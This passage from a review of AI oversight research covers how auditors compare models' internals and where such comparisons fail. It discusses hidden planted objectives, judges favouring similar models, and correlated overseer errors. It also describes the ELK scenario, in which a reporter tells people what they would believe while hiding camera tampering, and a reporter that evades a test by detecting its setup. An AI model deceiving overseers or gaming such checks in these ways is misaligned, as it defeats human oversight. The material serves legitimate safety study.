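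Neither direction exposes a blind spot that both models have. Suppose two X-ray models detect pneumonia only by recognising the traces a portable machine leaves in the image. A synthetic X-ray could keep those traces and omit the lungs without changing either model's activations, so the score would be perfect in both directions. A doctor might notice that the lungs were missing, but the search starts from random pixels, so it may produce images that nobody can interpret.

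### Comparing a target with a panel

Using several references makes it less likely that one model's peculiarities will set the standard. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, built such a panel in July 2026. From five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they held out one as the target and trained a single dictionary of 65,536 features on the activations of the other four. This is the atlas. To attach the target, they fitted a linear decoder that predicts its activations from the atlas features active on the same text. What the decoder can't predict is the residual:

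residual = h − Dz

Here h is the target's activations, D is the decoder, and z is the list of atlas feature strengths computed from the panel's activations. A second, smaller dictionary was then trained on the residual alone.

The method was tested on versions of Mistral and Qwen that had been given hidden objectives, such as promoting a made-up dessert brand or arguing for Ptolemy's model of the planets. In all six runs, the planted objective was the top-ranked feature in the residual. On Mistral, it ranked only 12th in a dictionary trained on the target alone and 9th in one trained jointly on two models. Suppressing the top residual directions cut the rate at which models expressed the objective from 100% to zero.

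These are good results, but the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for, and an auditor would not. They used that knowledge to rank features by how much more active each one was on text that expressed the objective than on control text.

A flaw that the target shares with the whole panel leaves no residual. If all four panel models and the target encode the same false belief, the atlas has a feature for it, the decoder learns how that feature affects the target's activations, and the subtraction removes it. The feature is still in the atlas, but nothing marks it as wrong, a limitation Wu and Che acknowledge. Conversely, if the target has a correct feature that the whole panel lacks, that feature ends up in the residual and looks suspicious.

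The results for Qwen depended heavily on which models were in the panel. Replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction changed its next-token predictions only slightly when the panel included Qwen (a KL divergence of about 0.18), but much more when it didn't (1.25). With Qwen left out, the residual contained features for justifying emergency powers and restrictions on the media. Wu and Che note that a panel with more closely related models might have absorbed these features.

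The residual can also miss a flaw that only the target has. Language models generally represent actors' names, whether or not they use them to judge a review. If the panel represents the names, the decoder may be able to predict the target's activations for them, even if only the target uses the names to choose its answer.

### Why crosscoders lean towards calling features shared

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained jointly on two or more models, in which each feature has a separate decoder vector for each model. With two models, A and B, researchers usually classify a feature by the relative lengths of its vectors:

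A's share = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A share near 0.5 means the feature is shared, and a share near 1 means it belongs to A alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that training favours shared features because it minimises the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors. A shared feature reduces both errors while taking up only one place in the dictionary. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model, every type of crosscoder they tested learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

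A crosscoder can reserve part of its dictionary for each model and fix the other model's vectors there at zero. This recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but usually produced more false positives. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen, it found several features for pro-China narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. A standard crosscoder found only one broad pro-China feature, which was less clearly exclusive to Qwen.

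Crosscoders can also make shared features look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that with one common training penalty, many features that seemed exclusive to a chat model were also present in its base model. Keeping only the strongest features led to far fewer of these errors.

A shared dictionary can also create some of the agreement that researchers then measure. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each, and it retained 96.6% of the variance that separate dictionaries explained. They warn that selecting the active features jointly across models guarantees that the same features are active in all of them. With an earlier method, the dictionary explained 63% of the variance in Gemma's activations when features were selected using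 all four models, but only 25% when they were selected using Gemma alone. Auditors should therefore select features separately for each model before counting how many are shared.

For auditors, wrongly calling a feature shared is probably the worse mistake, because a flaw with that label may never get a second look.

### Swapping internal states

In a swap, the auditor takes the part of one model's state that should hold a particular variable, puts it into another model, and tests whether the second model behaves as if the variable had changed. Unlike the tests above, a swap lets the auditor choose the variable and predict the result without assuming the reference is right.

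Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, used small networks that see a series of objects and then have to produce the same number of response tokens. Suppose the reference has seen five objects and the target has seen two. A swap has five steps:

1. Record both models' activations.
2. Rotate each model's activations with its own trained rotation, so that the first few numbers hold the count and the rest hold everything else.
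3. Replace the target's first few numbers with the reference's.
4. Rotate the result back and put it into the target.
5. Let the target continue. If the swap works, it produces five responses instead of two.

In symbols, the target's new activations are

h_new = Q_T⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_T h_T + D Q_R h_R]

where h_T and h_R are the two models' activations, Q_T and Q_R are the rotations (which may include a change of scale), I leaves every number unchanged, and D keeps the first few numbers and sets the rest to zero. (The formula assumes that the two models have the same number of activations.) Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions and within each model, and reports the success rate for the worst direction.

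Swaps between recurrent networks and transformers mostly failed, even though both did the task almost perfectly and their hidden states looked fairly similar on CKA and RSA. The failures revealed a difference in how the networks count. A recurrent network carries a running count from one token to the next, while the transformers in this study recomputed the count at each step. Swapping was also stricter than stitching, which gave nearly perfect results even when the map was limited to two dimensions.

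Similar activations don't guarantee a successful swap, even between two models of the same family. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M. After scaling, the mapped states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. They then replaced the larger model's entire state with various alternatives while it answered multi-step reasoning questions.

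| State placed in the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own state | 8.8% |
| The smaller model's mapped state, rescaled | 0.8% |
| A mapped state from a different question | 0.5% |
| All zeros | 0.3% |
| A random state of normal size | 0% |

The first row shows that the procedure itself did no damage. The mapped state for the right question did little better than one for the wrong question, so the larger model could use almost none of the information in it. This doesn't prove that the models lack shared knowledge, because Zhang and Xin trained the map to reproduce activations, not to make them usable. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* successfully swapped countries' capitals using maps fitted in a similar way.

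Swaps can distinguish a shared flaw from shared understanding if the auditor defines the variable by the correct rule. In the film-review example, the variable should be the sentiment of the text. The reference reads a positive review and the target reads a negative one, and both reviews mention the "negative" actor. If both models judge the text, swapping this variable should change the target's verdict to positive. If both rely on the name, the swap should change nothing, because the name is the same in both reviews.

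A trained rotation can make this test succeed for the wrong reason. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe the problem within a single model in *Parasite Features*. Suppose one direction in the model's activations distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the two so that swapping the subject's gender changes "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. They found such a map in Pythia 1B and proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs are well enough separated.

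A more plausible feature had the same problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. The swaps worked, for example changing the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when the researchers deleted the two directions they had found with the map, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model may have compensated for the loss, as language models sometimes do, but the simplest explanation is that it doesn't normally use those directions to carry.

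The same thing could happen in a swap between two film-review models that rely on the name. If the reference encodes the text's sentiment without using it, a map could connect that information to whatever controls the target's verdict. Auditors should therefore also delete the swapped directions from each model separately. Here, deleting them from the reference would hardly affect its answers, showing that it wasn't using them.

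### A design with known right and wrong models

The most direct way to find out whether a match can distinguish right targets from wrong ones is to make some of each. Smith and colleagues' experiment, which stitched networks that recognise colours to networks that recognise shapes, did this for stitching. For the film reviews, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write test reviews that combine positive and negative text with each actor's name equally often, so that the name and the text disagree in half of them.
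2. Train 20 clean controls of the target's size on reviews where the name doesn't predict the label.
3. Train 20 shortcut controls on reviews where it always does.
4. Check the controls on the reviews where name and text disagree. Clean controls should follow the text, and shortcut controls should follow the name.
5. Measure how closely each control matches the reference on the test reviews, and do the same for untrained copies of the target.
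6. Choose a threshold for a match using the controls alone, and only then score the target.

The untrained copies provide a floor, since even random networks can look alike. The pattern of matches also helps to locate the problem:

| Clean controls | Shortcut controls | Untrained copies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Don't match | Don't match | A match is evidence against this shortcut |
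| Match | Match | Don't match | The measure can't separate the text from the name |
| Match | Match | Match | The score mostly reflects the inputs or the architecture |
| Don't match | Match | Don't match | The reference itself may rely on the name |

The last row gives the auditor a reason to examine the reference but doesn't prove that it is flawed. In the four-input example, the reference (3a, b) correctly uses b, but its CKA is 0.99 with a control that encodes only a and 0.35 with one that encodes (a, 2b). The auditor has to check the reference's answers on the reviews where name and text disagree.

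The controls also provide estimates of the two match rates used in Bayes' theorem, though with 20 controls of each kind these estimates are somewhat uncertain. Suppose 18 of the clean controls match the reference and none of the shortcut controls do. The true match rate for shortcut models could still plausibly be as high as 14%. At that rate, a match would raise the probability that the target is right from 50% to about 87%, rather than to the 100% implied by a rate of zero.

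Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, used a similar design with attributions. Alongside the model under test, they trained one model on data balanced by sex and another to predict sex. They divided the images into regions, ranked the regions by importance to each model, and compared the rankings. If the tested model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's even after allowing for what both share with the balanced model, the tested model may be using features linked to sex. The method detected differences in how strongly sex and the label were associated in the training data, in tasks that involved predicting hair colour from photographs, fluid around the lungs from X-rays and Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. It doesn't require anyone to see the cue, which matters because doctors generally can't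 identify a patient's sex from a brain scan. But the evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the model depends on those regions.

A known bad model can be a more useful reference than a known good one. Grant fine-tuned copies of a small DeepSeek model to be either toxic or non-toxic. Swaps worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But non-toxic models matched each other no better than they matched toxic ones, so comparing models with a non-toxic reference wouldn't have identified the toxic ones.

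If the auditor already suspects a shortcut, the target's answers on conflicting inputs are better evidence than any comparison of internals. The controls are most useful for estimating how often a measure would miss a shortcut that nobody suspects. A planted name may be much easier to detect than a natural flaw, so it is worth planting several shortcuts, including subtle ones, and judging the measure by the one it detects worst.

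## What does this mean for overseeing models stronger than their overseers?

An overseer's usefulness depends on how many of the stronger model's mistakes it catches. A smaller model whose internals closely match the stronger model's may make the same mistakes and fail to flag them, so similarity alone is a poor reason to choose it. The number it catches depends on its own accuracy and on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

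### A circular standard

Many proposals for scalable oversight have a smaller, more trusted model check a larger model's work. Developers could use the yardstick to certify the smaller model as an overseer if its internals resemble the larger model's, reasoning that it must understand the work to review it. They could also trust a particular verdict more when the two models agree internally, for example when truth probes accept the same claim in both.

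In each case the reasoning is circular because the model being overseen is also the reference. Suppose a strong model writes software and wrongly represents an insecure way of storing passwords as safe. One candidate overseer makes the same mistake, while another correctly represents the method as dangerous. If the two are otherwise alike, the first is chosen because it resembles the strong model more closely. Probes in both models then classify the insecure code as safe, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

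Likeness can still help rule out hopeless candidates, since a small model that can't follow the code at all would probably match the strong model poorly. But among competent candidates, likeness favours those with the strong model's flaws. In Aguilar and colleagues' distillation experiment, for example, the student that matched its teacher's internals exposed fewer of the teacher's errors.

### Judges favour models like themselves

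Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity affects models that grade or train other models. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares answers rather than internals. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would achieve. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and each question has m options, then

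chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models with averages of 0.8 and 0.7 on four-option questions have a chance agreement of 0.58. If they agree 79% of the time, their CAPA is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. The formula assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly, so a wrong option that both models tend to pick raises the score.

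Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models to thousands of hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arose because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After allowing for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

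Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it accepts mistakes it would also make. Either way, preventing a model from judging its own answers isn't enough.

The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. These models are far behind today's best, and all the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. If the trend has continued, though, developers who choose a more capable overseer will often get one whose errors are more like those of the model it checks.

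### Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this method to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and found that the stronger model can outperform the weaker one. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. They first trained the weaker models, the supervisors, on each task, so the supervisors started out ahead.

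| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

Students gained more when their answers had been less similar to the supervisor's (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). After controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation was −0.35. Part of the gain came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. On questions where the supervisor was right and a student trained on correct labels was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time.

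There is also a theoretical reason to value disagreement here. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended an earlier proof that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − remaining disagreement between them

If the supervisor's average squared error is 10 and the average squared difference between the strong student and the supervisor is still 4 after training, the student's error is at most 6. This bound holds if the student's features can express the correct answer, the functions it can learn form a convex set (the average of any two is also in the set), and training brings the student about as close to the supervisor's labels as that set allows. Under these conditions, the remaining disagreement comes from labels that the student's features can't reproduce, and failing to reproduce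 them brings the student closer to the truth. An auditor who scored the student by its similarity to the supervisor would count this improvement as a fault.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out which of the supervisor's errors a student copies when both models are linear regressions. The student learns the directions with the most variance first and copies the supervisor's errors there in full. It copies only a small fraction of the errors in directions it has barely begun to learn. If the task depends only on the high-variance directions, the errors in the other directions are noise, and the student outperforms the supervisor by not learning them. Training for too long copies this noise as well, so the student does best when training stops early.

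The student also learns to ignore features that the supervisor can't represent. Suppose the correct answer is a + b, the two features are independent, and the supervisor represents only a. The best labels it can give are a, so a student that could represent both features learns to output a, however many examples it sees. Wu and colleagues' guarantee that the student will outperform the supervisor doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that both models can represent everything relevant.

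If large models behave similarly, weak-to-strong training would remove much of the supervisor's random error but pass its systematic errors on to the student. The supervisor would then be poorly suited to oversee the student, because both would have the same systematic errors.

### A more accurate overseer or a more independent one?

Suppose developers have to choose between two overseers for a strong model that is wrong about 10% of true-or-false claims. Overseer A is wrong about 20% of the claims, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the strong model's. Overseer B is wrong about 12%, with a correlation of 0.5. If p_S and p_O are the error rates of the strong model and the overseer, the formula for false agreement gives

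share of the strong model's errors missed = p_O + ρ × √[p_O(1 − p_O) × (1 − p_S) / p_S]

All the figures in this table are illustrative:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's error rate | 20% | 12% |
| Error correlation with the strong model | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Strong model's errors missed | 32% | 61% |
| Claims on which the two models disagree | 24% | 10% |
| Share of those claims that the strong model got wrong | 29% | 40% |

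B misses nearly twice as many errors as A despite being more accurate. It would miss fewer than A only if its error correlation fell below about 0.2. However, A raises many more false alarms. If people can review only 10% of all claims, chosen at random from those on which the models disagree, they will find about 29% of the strong model's errors with A and 39% with B. A is better only if they have time to review most of its objections.

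The formula also shows that oversight gets harder as the strong model improves. If the strong model's error rate fell to 1% and the correlation stayed at 0.1, A would miss 60% of the strong model's errors instead of 32%.

The example assumes a large difference in correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues paired probes across model families, the correlation fell by at most about 0.1, and the probes did better than the models' own answers because they were more accurate. If A's correlation were 0.25 and B's 0.35, A would miss 50% of the strong model's errors and B 46%, so B, the more accurate overseer, would catch more of them. Accuracy is therefore often the better criterion, but developers can't assume so for a particular pair. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and shared errors on data like those the overseer will face.

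Their results also show how far to trust a claim that two models both accept. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that on three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims a typical pair of models both accepted were false. For pairs of probes, the range was 5% to 22%. On simple factual statements, the share was under 3% for both kinds of pair. Half of the claims were false by design, so these shares would be lower where false claims are rarer.

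### Adding more judges

If one overseer misses too much, developers can ask several models to vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is approximately

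effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation]

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

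People disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. The best judge is also known only in hindsight, so someone without labels might have picked a worse one. But the result isn't limited to one panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

Panels can do much better on questions with definite answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 maths problems and only six of 198 difficult science questions. Four of those six errors reflected a convention or heuristic that all the models followed. On one question about an accelerating object, for instance, they all made the same modelling assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Random calculation slips rarely produce a unanimous wrong answer because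 they lead to many different ones, but a shared assumption leads every model to the same number.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) explain in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* why the judges' scores can't reveal such errors. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between judges but leaves the error they share. If five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five may have overrated it by 3. The scores are the same either way, so analyzing them alone can't show which is true.

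Shared errors do more damage when a developer uses the panel to select answers. The figures below come from Afrin and Shihab's formulas, applied to five judges who each have an error variance of 1. The last row assumes that a model writes 100 equally good answers, the developer keeps the one with the highest average score, and the panel's errors are normally distributed and independent from one answer to the next.

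| | Independent judges | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement (variance between judges) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Variance of the panel's average error | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected overrating of the selected answer | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The judges with correlated errors disagree half as much, so they look more reliable, but their average is worse and the selected answer benefits more from their mistakes. Training a model to score well with the panel would also select for the panel's errors.

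Researchers sometimes estimate the error shared by a panel of judges by comparing the panel with one stronger judge. But Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in the stronger judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. If the stronger judge has the same biases as the panel, the comparison hides them. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that the standard method gives no sign of this. The paper proposes a method for estimating how much the stronger judge shares the panel's errors, but every real panel it tested failed a preliminary check of that method's assumptions.

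Afrin and Shihab's solution uses two outside standards whose errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. They suggest an exact checking program and a model outside the panel, since two similar language models would probably share errors. An auditor may therefore gain little from adding a second strong model as a reference, and could gain much more from a source of answers that isn't a language model.

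### What the model knows and what people would believe

An overseer that can read the strong model's internals may still not learn what the model knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and then tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond. To predict that video, the system has to represent the tampering in some form.

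The developers therefore train a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internals and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in training:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

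The translator and the simulator give the same answers when people can see what happened, and they have exactly the same training loss. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

Better feedback doesn't fully solve this. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that depends only on a system's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem doesn't show that a dishonest system is likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that use the system's internals.

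Comparing the reporter's internals with those of a reference model won't identify the translator either. A truth probe trained on human labels is a simple reporter. If probes in two models are trained on the same labels, both may track what people would believe, and they may match very closely. Transferring a probe from one model to another doesn't show which kind of reporter it is. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it should work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on how a particular predictor represents the world. It might transfer between models with similar representations, but the simulator would too.

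Christiano and colleagues considered turning this difference into a test by penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A bad reporter could pass by checking whether it is attached to the predictor it expects and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describe proposals from a public contest, discuss comparing the reporter with a known bad model instead. If the reporter's internals resemble those of a model that predicts human beliefs, the reporter is probably a human simulator. But a human simulator with scrambled internals could give the same answers without recognisably resembling that model.

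These counterexamples show what could go wrong, but they don't show what training usually produces. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject any method that could conceivably fail. In practice, a reporter's resemblance to a model of human beliefs would be a useful warning, but a lack of resemblance would be much weaker evidence that the reporter is honest.

### What comparisons can still do

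Comparing internals can reveal specific gaps in an overseer's knowledge. Suppose a probe shows that the strong model represents which parts of a program handle untrusted input, and no probe can find this in the overseer. The developers then have a reason to test the overseer on such code, and to send that code to human reviewers in the meantime. The tests may show that the overseer doesn't need this information, or that it has the information in a form the probes couldn't read. Gaps in the strong model deserve the same attention, because the overseer may represent a danger that the strong model doesn't.

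Comparing the two models can also help reviewers decide what to check. They can start with the claims on which the models disagree, then check the claims that both accept with the least confidence. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, ranking accepted claims by the more accurate probe's confidence found shared errors slightly better than ranking them by the confidence of whichever probe was less certain, but identifying the more accurate probe requires labelled data. Reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted claims, because both models may be confident about a shared error. If reviewers can reliably recognise false claims and find none in a random sample of 300, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted claims are false.

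The most direct check is to measure how many of the strong model's errors the overseer catches on tasks with known answers, such as programs with thorough tests, proofs that a computer can verify, or correct work in which the developers have planted mistakes. A strong model with a 10% error rate would make about 100 errors in 1,000 claims. If the overseer missed 32 of them, its true miss rate would probably lie between 23% and 42%. This is enough to distinguish overseer A from overseer B without comparing their internals.

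A good result on these tasks may not carry over to work that people can't check, where a human simulator would give wrong answers. Developers can reduce this problem by including cases that look convincing but have a known flaw. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, then using that person's account of what happened as the correct answer. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. It would miss one that simulates an observer who thinks of every trick a person could devise, and that reporter would still not mention tampering that relied on something no person understands.
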